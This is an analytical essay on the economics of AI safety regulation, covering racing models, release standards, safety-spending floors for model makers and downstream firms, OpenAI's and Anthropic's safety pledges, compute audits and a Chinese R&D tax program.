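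A company's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at the lower rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with "pacing," in which the companies stay at the safe level once their capabilities are equal. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a number that measures how dangerous it is to race from the safe level.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and they can't sustain pacing.
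- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but permanent racing can't.

In one illustration, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which is between them, so either pattern can last. If the rival never stops racing, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. This difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing.

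In this middle range, a law could move both companies from racing to pacing, and neither would then want to go back. Below the lower threshold, both would always be tempted to break the law, so it would need much stronger enforcement.

Faster safety progress makes it easier for companies to keep their development in step with safety. But if risk rises in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety, racing can continue even when safety advances almost as fast as companies can advance capabilities. The gap then widens so slowly that racing stays fairly safe for a long time. A law that funded more safety research might therefore not end the race.

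Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that hide new models until they deploy them. In much of the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the hidden period is short, because a long one lets a company build a large lead before its rival notices. Requiring companies to disclose their internal models could help them restrain each other, even if the law required no safety spending.

The two models differ on whether enough danger stops a race because their assumptions differ. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies choose their budgets once and the first to finish wins a prize, so a company that slows down makes a rival more likely to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish line, and companies can see what their rivals do and respond. A leader that pauses stops the best available AI model from getting more dangerous until its rival catches up.

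Real AI companies watch and respond to each other's releases, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than the model with a prize. The model with a prize would fit better if the first company to automate its own research would gain a permanent lead. But the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't have safety budgets. Safety improves at the same rate whatever they do, so the model describes how fast companies go, not what they spend.

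### How much one company can do alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between one company's restraint and a common rule. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their compute goes to capability research. Gan sets up the model so that racing companies choose 50% and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. The common rule that maximizes the companies' joint profits cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute, nearly a halt, and lowers the risk to 6%.

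If one company adopts that tiny share alone, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one under the common rule. The risk also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four.

Gan then raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute without limiting capability research. The companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, so the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, the risk would be 4.1%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 29, 2026 to do little to slow the companies. Six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits in the accord but accepted no limit on speed.

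The size of this response isn't realistic. A company that puts 25% of its compute into safety and 75% into capability research has none left to serve customers. Gan's model allows this because it leaves out income from customers, but a real company would soon need that money. The direction of the effect is still concerning, because a rule that mandates safety spending without specifying which other spending must shrink could leave capability research untouched or even increase it.

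### Which part of the budget should pay

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. The model covers a "takeoff period" of about 18 months, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. It starts with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

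Moving compute from customers to safety work gives customers less service now but doesn't delay any new model. Moving it from capability research slows progress, which leaves more time for safety research before each advance. In Gan's main case, a unit of safety compute therefore reduces risk by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. But slower progress also makes customers wait longer for better models and for any compute freed up for them when the takeoff period ends.

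Which source is cheaper depends on how much customers would gain when that period ends. Gan values their service by the square root of their compute, so doubling the compute less than doubles the value. Capability research is the cheaper source if

√(customers' later share ÷ their current share) − 1 < 0.34

Gan applies this test after customers have given up some compute and hold 35.2%. The threshold is then a later share of 63.5%. The table compares the two sources by how much each reduces the total hazard per unit of service customers lose.

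| Customers' share after the takeoff period | Increase in the value of their service | Reduction if customers pay | Reduction if capability research pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 13% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If customers will later be able to use nearly all the compute, the compute for required safety work should come from their current share. If they won't be able to use any more than before, they lose less from a delay, and some of the compute should come from capability research too.

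Gan next considers a case where customers give up 11.5% of the value of their service during the takeoff period. Safety's share of all compute starts at more than a third and drops back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a version with a lower starting risk. Holding safety's share at about 15% throughout, with the same loss to customers, lowers the 75% risk only to about 58%.

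These percentages are outputs of a calibrated model, not estimates of what a law would achieve. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut that risk to 40%. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumed, the same compute would reduce the risk by less.

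The choice between sources also depends on how much compute already goes to capability research. Gan finds that if research gets more than 64% of compute, safety spending should come out of research, regardless of how much compute customers could use later. Research's share may be that high at Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, though not all of that was research.

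In Gan's model, the regulator decides where the compute for safety comes from, and the company has no goals of its own. If a company in a close race could choose, it would probably protect its capability research, but it couldn't take all the compute from serving customers. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep improving their models to justify multi-trillion-dollar valuations, and to stop customers from moving to cheaper providers. A legislature that wants the compute to come from capability research would probably have to require that in the law.

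### Quality standards and waiting periods

Competition also affects how a release condition works. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), which Qi calls preliminary, models two companies whose AI systems become better and safer the longer the companies develop them. The first to release gets the larger share of the market, which is 70% in Qi's numerical example. In that example, quality rises over time from zero toward one. The companies release at a quality of about 0.32, while the best release for society would be at about 0.93.

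A minimum standard of 0.93 solves this problem. Neither company can beat the other by selling a model that falls below it, so both keep working until they reach it.

Qi argues that a mandatory waiting period would backfire if companies had to freeze their models during the review, because they would submit them earlier, in a less finished state, to keep the same release date. In Qi's example, a wait half as long as the original development time would lower quality from 0.32 to about 0.17 and raise the harm by almost half. If companies could keep improving their models while they waited, Qi finds that quality would rise instead.

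The argument for the backfire seems to contain a mistake. In Qi's payoff formula, the wait postpones both companies' profits by the same amount of time, so it reduces the rewards for leading and following by the same percentage. That gives neither company a reason to submit earlier. They should submit the same models as before and release them later.

The law could still backfire in this way if something else set the release date. For example, a company that had to launch before a foreign rival might submit an unfinished model to leave time for the review.

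Qi's case for a standard is stronger, but it assumes that a better model is also a safer one. A more capable model can be more dangerous, so a real standard would have to measure safety separately. Qi also notes that a standard nobody can define precisely may act as a delay, citing Europe's repeated delays in writing technical standards for its AI Act.

With a workable standard, competition could even increase safety spending. If two companies have finished training and have only safety work left before release, the one that finishes that work first gets the customers. Both then have a reason to put more people and compute into it, or to find a quicker way to pass the tests.

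### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The best-known example of competitive pressure on a safety commitment comes from Anthropic. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026.

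Anthropic's reasoning was close to the two-company example. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

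Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded nobody should rely on any AI company's safety promises. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Mowshowitz thought that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the matter but didn't seem wrong.

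Anthropic's decision to drop its promise is fairly good evidence that a company finds it hard to keep a costly promise its rivals haven't made. It is weaker evidence about budgets, because the promise was about what Anthropic would do in the future, and no published figure shows that its safety spending fell. A company also has an interest in blaming its competitors for a decision it wanted to make anyway.

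Anthropic has shown restraint since then, too. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei put the Mythos delay at four months. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that by November 30 the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Competition evidently doesn't rule out acting alone, but a company has less to lose by pausing if its rivals seem likely to follow. The heads of rival companies had publicly backed a slowdown before this pause, although The Business Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* that it was unclear how far they would go.

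Amodei (2026) also asks for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI development. Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may want such rules because common limits reduce the pressure to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who give a less flattering explanation, that government intervention could protect the leading companies and their profits. The same law could reduce the pressure to cut corners and also protect those profits.

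### Rivals outside the law's reach

A release condition can cover any company that sells in the country, wherever it is based. It works less well against models that anyone can download, including those from Chinese companies, because people can copy a model once its maker publishes it abroad.

In the two-company example, suppose A and B both run the required program but each loses $60 million in profit to a foreign rival that doesn't. Each ends up $30 million worse off instead of $30 million better off. They would have to obey the law but would now have good reason to oppose it.

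Foreign competition may also limit how strict a rule can be. The AI Futures Project assumes that a rival would need about a year to catch up with the leading company. If the common rule in Gan's race model can delay progress by at most 12 months, it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Without that limit, it lowers the risk to 6%.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules to stay ahead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained this way would soon disappear. But short leads are also a reason to oppose safety rules, because if an American company is only three months ahead, a three-month review could use up its whole lead.

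How much this matters depends on why the gap is small. If Chinese companies keep up mainly by learning from American models and published methods, a rule that slows American releases will slow them as well, and the gap will stay the same. If they are making most of their progress independently, the same rule could let them overtake American companies. Abiri's evidence that AI capabilities spread quickly gives some support to the first explanation, but a shrinking gap is consistent with both.

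A domestic rule might also change what other countries do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race, so restraint could make them less afraid of falling behind. This is plausible for governments, which can negotiate and watch each other, but less so for a Chinese company that sees a chance to win customers while its American competitors wait for approval.

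## Rules for model makers and rules for the companies that build on their models

Many AI products involve two companies. A model maker trains a general-purpose model, and a downstream company turns it into a product, such as software that summarizes doctors' notes. A safety rule can apply to either company or to both. If it applies to only one, the other may respond by spending less on safety.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak rule that applies only to downstream companies can make a product less safe than having no rule. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in July 2026.

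### A game with two companies

In the simplest version of the economic model, the companies choose only how much safety to add. The maker first brings its AI model to a safety level b0, which costs it b0². The downstream company then raises the level to b1, which costs it (b1 − b0)². Because the costs are squared, each extra step costs a company more than its last one. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

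The numbers in this example are invented. Revenue is 4 · b1, in millions of dollars, and each company gets half. (The first version of the paper lets the companies bargain over the share, but this example fixes it.) The profits are therefore

maker: 2 · b1 − b0²

downstream company: 2 · b1 − (b1 − b0)²

With no rule, the downstream company adds one unit of safety, whatever level it starts from, because going further would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The model maker knows this, so it expects each unit it adds to raise the final level by one unit, and it also stops at one. The product reaches a safety level of 2. Each company spends $1 million and earns $3 million.

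Now suppose a law requires the finished product to reach 1.9 and holds only the downstream company responsible. This law changes the maker's decision, although a rule that demands less than companies already do normally has no effect. If the maker spends nothing, the downstream company would stop at 1 without the law but has to reach 1.9 with it. The maker can therefore spend nothing and collect $3.8 million, which is more than the $3 million it earned before. The downstream company spends $3.61 million and keeps only $0.19 million, but that is still better than abandoning the product.

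The table shows this case and several others, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Maker spends | Downstream company spends | Total spending | Maker's profit | Downstream company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 for the downstream company | 1.9 | 0 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 0.19 |
| 2.2 for the downstream company | 2.2 | 0.01 | 4.40 | 4.41 | 4.39 | 0 |
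| 1.1 for the maker | 2.1 | 1.21 | 1 | 2.21 | 2.99 | 3.20 |
| 1.1 for the maker, 2.2 for the downstream company | 2.2 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.42 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Under the 1.9 floor, total safety spending rises by about 80% while safety falls by 5%. Spending rises because one company doing nearly all the safety work pays far more than two companies sharing it. An official who looked only at the downstream company's accounts would see its safety spending more than triple and might conclude the law was working.

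In this example, any downstream floor between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. A floor just above 1.5 lowers it by about a quarter. If the floor is below 1.5, the maker keeps investing because it would earn less by relying on the floor. The range that lowers safety is wider if the maker gets more of the revenue. It starts at 1.75 if the maker's share is a quarter, and at about 1.26 if its share is three quarters.

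*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that downstream companies are often smaller and less technically capable than model makers. Safety work may therefore cost them more. If it cost the downstream company twice as much, the product's safety would reach 1.5 without a rule. A downstream floor between 1 and 1.5 would then lower safety, and the drop could be as much as a third.

The jump in total spending depends on the revenue share being fixed, though. If the companies could renegotiate the share once they knew about the 1.9 floor, and chose the one that maximized their joint profit, the maker would take about 88% of the revenue and do half of the safety work, because otherwise the downstream company couldn't cover its costs. Safety would still fall to 1.9, but total spending would also fall, from $2 million to about $1.8 million.

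### Floors for both companies

If the law requires 1.1 from the maker and 2.2 from the downstream company, safety rises to 2.2 and both companies earn $3.19 million, more than without a law. Requiring 2.2 only from the downstream company produces the same safety at almost twice the cost and leaves that company with no profit.

The companies couldn't reach this outcome just by promising to. Once the maker had brought the model to 1.1, the downstream company would earn slightly more by adding 1 unit than by adding the promised 1.1. The maker would then earn $2.99 million, less than if it had never agreed, so it wouldn't make the extra investment. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device because it assures each company that the other will do its part.

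Much stricter floors would also work in the example. With floors of 2 and 4, safety doubles and each company earns $4 million. With floors of 3 and 6, safety triples and profits are the same as at the start. Companies that split the work evenly would drop the product only if the law required a final level above 8. These figures are too optimistic because they depend on customers paying as much for the sixth unit of safety as for the first.

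Covering both companies isn't enough if the maker's floor is too low. If the law required 0.5 from the maker and 1.9 from the downstream company, the maker would cut its contribution from 1 to 0.5 and the product would still end up at 1.9. A maker's floor of 0.9 would prevent this.

A rule for the model maker alone doesn't backfire, according to the June 2025 revision of Laufer and colleagues' paper. In the example, it either changes nothing or raises safety. Yildirim's (2026) headline, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is therefore too broad, though the article explains that the problem comes from regulating downstream companies but not model makers.

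Laufer and colleagues also let the companies invest in performance, or how well the product does its job. In the revised version, they solved this game for 105,651 combinations of floors and again found some that lowered safety and others that raised both companies' profits. In simulations for the first version, when the law covered only the downstream company, the maker invested only in performance and left safety to its customer. A rule meant to increase safety spending could therefore leave a model maker spending nothing on safety.

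The backfire can happen only if the maker would invest in safety without a rule. In the game, both companies do so because customers pay for safety. A hospital, for example, will pay for accurate summaries of its doctors' notes, so a weak rule for medical software could lead the maker to work less on accuracy. But if revenue didn't depend on safety at all, as is nearly the case for safeguards against biological weapons, neither company in the game would invest without a rule, and even a weak rule could only help.

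### Competing downstream companies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found no such backfire in a model where one AI maker supplies several competing companies. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use an AI chatbot. The chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, which would cost the agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the maker and the agencies can make such accidents rarer, for instance by collecting more data for safety training.

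The maker invests in safety first. Each agency then bargains with the maker over the fee for using the model, decides how much safety work to add, and competes with the other agencies for customers. Each extra piece of data prevents fewer accidents than the last but costs the same to collect, so an agency adds data only until the model reaches a certain level of safety.

Suppose this level is 100 and the maker's work brings the model to 40, so each agency adds 60. A downstream floor of 90 changes nothing, but a floor of 120 makes each agency add 80 while the maker stays at 40. Tsoy proves that a downstream floor never leads the maker to invest less, and in some cases the maker invests more.

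A floor for the maker doesn't lower safety either, but it may not raise it. If the law required the maker to reach 70, the maker would spend more on safety, but each agency would add only 30 and the total would stay at 100. This could still save money overall, because the maker does the work once for all the agencies. To make the product safer, the law would have to require more than 100 from the maker.

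Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. In the races between model makers, competition has the opposite effect.

The maker may invest too little in safety because it benefits from a safer model only through higher fees. It bargains over those fees after paying for the safety work, and it gets only part of what that work is worth to the agencies. Suppose it gets half, charges a flat fee, and contributes to safety in proportion to the square root of the data it collects. By Tsoy's formula, it would then collect about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit, as long as the agencies still do some safety work themselves.

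A minimum standard for the maker could correct this, and a moderate one could also raise the industry's total profit. An overly strict standard could make the model unprofitable and drive the maker out of the market. A strict downstream standard could similarly lead the agencies to stop using AI. The safety work planned for those products would then be cut from the budget, as it is when a company drops a release.

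### Why the results differ

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which assumes quadratic costs and doesn't directly model bargaining and competition between downstream companies. But the difference seems to come from how downstream companies respond to a less safe model and from when the companies settle the price. Competition probably isn't the reason, because in Tsoy's model an agency's safety investment doesn't depend on how much its rivals invest.

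In Laufer and colleagues' game, the downstream company adds a fixed amount of safety when there is no floor. If the maker contributes one unit less, the final product has one unit less, and the maker loses revenue. A floor removes this penalty by making the downstream company make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, the agencies would do so even without a floor, because they always bring the AI model up to the same safety level. A floor below that level gives the maker no new reason to cut back.

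The effect of a floor also depends on when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' game, they settle how to share the revenue before the maker invests, so the maker can hand over an unsafe model and still collect its share. Suppose instead that the companies in the example bargained over a flat fee after the maker had invested, and split the remaining profit equally. Without a rule, final safety would be 3, because the downstream company would keep all the extra revenue from its own safety work. With a downstream floor of 2.9, a maker that did nothing would earn $1.6 million instead of $3 million, because its customer would face high costs and refuse to pay much. The maker would therefore keep investing, and no floor below 3 would backfire.

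Tsoy's timing seems closer to how most companies buy AI, because they usually pay for access to a finished model. But they need to know how safe the model is before they can bargain for a lower price. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes research on an "accountability horizon," beyond which companies can see little of the supply chain. A company that buys a model through an intermediary may not know how the maker tested it. If the price doesn't reflect safety, the maker in Tsoy's model loses its main reason to invest in safety.

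Neither paper uses data on what companies spend. Laufer and colleagues call it "prohibitive" to assess each possible rule empirically, and Tsoy takes the relationship between training data and accidents from earlier research on machine learning. To find out which model is closer to the truth, researchers would need data on a maker's safety spending before and after a rule for downstream companies, the maker's contracts with those companies, and the safety of the finished products. Both papers also assume the government enforces its rules perfectly.

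Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks from the model, which covers common, relatively minor errors that more training data can reduce, such as offensive replies or unqualified advice. The model gives no reason to expect downstream companies to make up for a maker's neglect of the most dangerous risks.

### Who should bear the duty

Downstream companies know much more than model makers about how people will use a product. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends regulating the uses and effects of AI systems instead of their technical features, though it also recommends covering the whole chain of risk. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer gives the example of software that summarizes doctors' notes. The software company can test it in a clinic, arrange for people to review the summaries and watch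 for errors, while the model maker can't anticipate every clinical use.

Model makers generally have more expertise and money than downstream companies, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, and downstream companies depend on them for information about a model's limits. A medical software company, for example, can't easily find weaknesses that its product inherited from the underlying model. In both economic models, downstream companies can replace the maker's safety work with their own. Where they can't, a strict rule on downstream companies may force them to demand a safer model or drop the product. But the product can still pass if the required tests miss the inherited weaknesses.

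A rule that covers only model makers also has gaps. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* objected to New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 bill on the most capable AI models, because it placed duties only on their developers. The project, a technology trade association's policy blog, argued that the bill would slow innovation without meaningfully improving safety. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a strict enough rule for the maker does improve safety, but adding a rule for the downstream company improves it further. The game assumes that the downstream company can only add safety, but Laufer and colleagues mention evidence that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, particularly if anyone can download it. A law that covered only the maker wouldn't stop a customer from weakening those safeguards.

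The best division of duties therefore depends on the harm. A downstream company is better placed to check whether a medical summary leaves out an allergy. Only the maker can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge before anyone else gets access to it. A criminal might also use the maker's own chatbot, with no downstream company involved.

Legislators could also change who pays for accidents without requiring specific safety work from either company. Tsoy finds that splitting existing liability between the maker and its customers would change neither their safety investments nor their profits, because the maker would recover its share of the cost through higher fees. This assumes that whoever is liable can pay. If a customer can't, moving its liability to a richer maker could raise safety spending.

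## Rules that fix a minimum share for safety

The simplest rule for moving resources toward safety is a spending floor, which sets a minimum share for safety. Unlike a limit on risk, a floor doesn't require a regulator to measure how dangerous a model is. But someone has to decide what counts as safety work, what total the share applies to, and how to check compliance. OpenAI once made such a promise voluntarily without settling those points.

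### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." The company disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, in May 2024.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received close to 20%. Managers also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* (daily.dev) traces that figure to a *New Yorker* investigation.

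The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. Because the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk as the company grew.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and the amount tripled every year after that, which is about how fast its spending on compute has grown. A team that got 20 units every year would have had 20% of the company's compute in the first year, 0.7% in the fourth, and 2% over all four years. With 5 units a year, it would have had 0.5% over the four years. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given the team a tiny share of its compute.

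The shortfall doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on safety overall, because other teams worked on it too. After the team's leaders resigned, Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would rely on "rigorous testing" and a close link between safety and capabilities. If the 20% had been a legal minimum with equally loose wording, the company could have tried to count that testing toward it.

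### A floor on published research

Three years after OpenAI's pledge, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed minimum shares of compute that the US government could enforce. Each leading AI company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% to do safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. These percentages are examples, and the safety minimum would start at about 5%.

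The full version would change Anthropic's budget drastically. If the one week of figures it has published is typical, Anthropic spends about 4% of its total compute on safety and would have to multiply that share by about six. The 5% starting floor would require hardly any extra compute and would mainly affect how much of its safety research Anthropic publishes.

The 70% minimum for customers is meant to shrink capability research. In Gan's race model, companies that had to spend more on safety also did more capability research, at the expense of customers. The minimum would prevent this. The AI Futures Project would also want companies to agree not to train models on customer data or on data they buy from other companies' AI systems. Otherwise, some of the work done for customers could contribute to capability research.

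The group would prefer a limit on risk over floors, with independent assessors deciding whether each company stays below the limit. It recommends floors as an earlier step because auditors can check a percentage more easily than a risk estimate. A common percentage would also be harder for a government to use to punish a company it disliked. But a constant share delays AI development mostly at lower levels of capability, and the group thinks extra time is worth more later, when the systems are more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

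### Why the rule would check publication

A regulator would struggle to decide whether each project was safety research, because the company knows far more about the project and so much of the work serves both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check whether the company published the work. By default, the company would have to publish all results and code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities became public.

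The idea is that a company gains little from capability research if its rivals can read the results, because it pays for the whole experiment but shares the benefit.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the floor forces the company to spend the compute on published research anyway. In an invented example, a company has to use $100 million worth of chips for such research. A capability project would be worth $150 million to the company if kept secret and $20 million if published, while a safety project would be worth $5 million. Publication removes most of the reward for cheating, but the company still gains $15 million more from the capability project. It would choose the safety project only if publishing the capability project helped rivals enough to reduce its value to the company below $5 million.

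Publication would still let outsiders spot the worst abuses, which may matter more than the change in incentives. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also allow for the rule working imperfectly. They assume that the 25% of compute reserved for safety would speed up capabilities as much as another 5% for capability research would.

The rule could also make the research less useful. Safety researchers learn most about a company's best models by working with the code and methods behind them, but a company that had to publish everything might limit them to an older model. Some work also loses its value when it becomes public, such as finding requests that get past a model's safeguards. A weaker publication rule would allow more relevant research but also make it easier to hide capability work.

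For this reason, the group suggests starting at 5%, which is low enough that little would go wrong even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government could then adjust the publication rules and raise the floor once the research seemed useful. The group also considers an alternative in which auditors would judge whether the work was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights. The government would adjust the floor more for larger gains. This design would let researchers use secret code, but it would rely on auditors' judgment, which the publication rule is meant to avoid.

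### Can companies use that much compute well?

About $2.5 billion would have been 25% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If 500 people there did safety research (an invented number), each would have had $5 million of computing power to use in those three months. Some research needs that much, and AI agents could run many more experiments than people can. The AI Futures Project would also let companies donate compute to AI safety nonprofits.

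A floor on safety computing rewards a company for using chips, whether or not it learns anything. The company could meet the floor most easily by running a few very large experiments, even if hiring fifty researchers would do more good. A floor on total safety spending would let it meet the requirement by hiring them, but auditors would then have to classify salaries as well as computing jobs.

Nobody has shown that 25% is the right level. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) also arrives at 25%, but from estimates that safety makes up 20% to 30% of the cost of building a nuclear plant. Those estimates are a poor guide to research budgets, since the nuclear money pays for equipment and procedures that engineers already know how to design.

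### How auditors would count the compute

Dean and Larsen propose a log of computing jobs. For a research job, the log lists the owner, which chips the job used and for how long, and the code and data involved. For a job that serves a customer, it lists the model, the account and the amount of text processed. Because companies use several kinds of chip, the method converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.

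AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into categories. Dean and Larsen give two sample disclosures, shown below as percentages of a company's compute.

| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2 | 1 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Capability research | 64 | 19 |
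| Other research | 4 | 11 |
| Idle chips | 7 | 7 |

These categories were designed for a cap on capability research, and a safety floor would need different ones. If checks for misuse counted as safety, the company in the first column would have a safety share of 8% and pass a 5% floor. If only research counted, its share would be 4% and it would fail, even if all the "other research" were about safety.

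Like Westover and Sheffield, Dean and Larsen define capability research broadly, so that it includes work that also makes models safer. If a rule set a minimum share for safety, that definition would give companies a reason to move people from mixed work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, to safety work with no commercial use. The share officially counted as safety would rise, but the models might not become safer.

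The company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects outside capability research. An independent auditor would verify the report. The projects would come from a random draw in which larger ones have a better chance of selection. If a tenth of the compute in that category really belonged to capability research, the chance that at least one mislabeled project appeared among the 30 would be

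1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 2% of the compute were mislabeled, the chance would be about 45%. A reader would still have to recognize the project as capability research from its description, so the sample would be best at catching large and obvious relabeling.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't reliable enough for companies under strong pressure to cheat, and their estimate of a 6% error assumes additional checks. If the error is six points of total compute, a company that reports 25% for safety might be spending 19%, which would still be a large increase for Anthropic, while one that reports 5% might be spending nothing. So the method is much better suited to a high minimum than to the low one the AI Futures Project would start with, though the publication rule would give auditors a second way to check. Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any single detail of the proposal.

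Auditors would also need to know how many chips the company has. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, separates two tasks: checking that the compute visible to auditors is split as reported, and checking that the company has no other compute. The second matters for a floor because the floor is a percentage of the company's total compute. A company with 100 units that reported only 80 could meet a 25% floor by using 20 for safety, although its true share would be 20%.

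These rules don't work if a company can turn auditors away. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that Anthropic had given the evaluation group METR employee-level access but could withdraw it at any time. Another pointed out that bank examiners have a legal right of entry. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies initially report their compute figures in the safety documents that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for false statements.

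### A research threshold in China

No country has required AI companies to spend a minimum share on safety, but governments have set minimum shares for other kinds of spending. The best measurements of relabeling come from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which used manufacturing firms' tax records to study a tax program called InnoCom.

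The program cuts the income tax rate to 15% for firms that spend enough on research and meet several other conditions. Since a reform in 2008, the normal rate has been 25%, and the minimum research spending has been 6% of sales for firms that sell less than 50 million yuan a year, 4% for those that sell between 50 and 200 million, and 3% for larger ones. Firms have to apply and pass a special audit.

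In 2011, unusually many firms reported research spending at or just above the threshold for their size, which was 6% of sales for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. Firms did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Among firms close enough to the thresholds to respond, the program raised reported research spending by about 10% for small firms, 17% for medium ones and 25% for large ones.

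Some of this research was other spending that firms had relabeled. Chinese accounting rules classify research as an administrative expense, along with office equipment, business travel and administrators' salaries. If a firm relabels a business trip as research, its other administrative expenses fall by the cost of the trip. Chen and colleagues found such a drop at each threshold. For large firms it was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research they needed to report. Using a model of how firms choose between doing research and relabeling, they estimated that relabeling made up 24.2% of all reported research spending.

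The 24.2% is a share of total reported research, and relabeling can make up a much larger share of the increase. A hypothetical firm with sales of 1 billion yuan and a profit of 100 million spends 20 million on research, or 2% of sales. If it reports 30 million, it qualifies for the lower tax rate and saves 10 million a year. If 24.2% of the 30 million is relabeled, the firm really spends about 23 million. Its actual research spending has then risen by less than 3 million, although it reports an increase of 10 million.

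The estimate is somewhat uncertain, because a drop in other administrative expenses could also mean that firms actually moved money into research or started counting research they had previously missed. Unlike a floor, the program was optional. Firms could ignore it and pay the normal rate, and about half or more of the large firms that could have responded did not. A compulsory floor would include the firms that find it hardest to increase real research, and they might relabel more.

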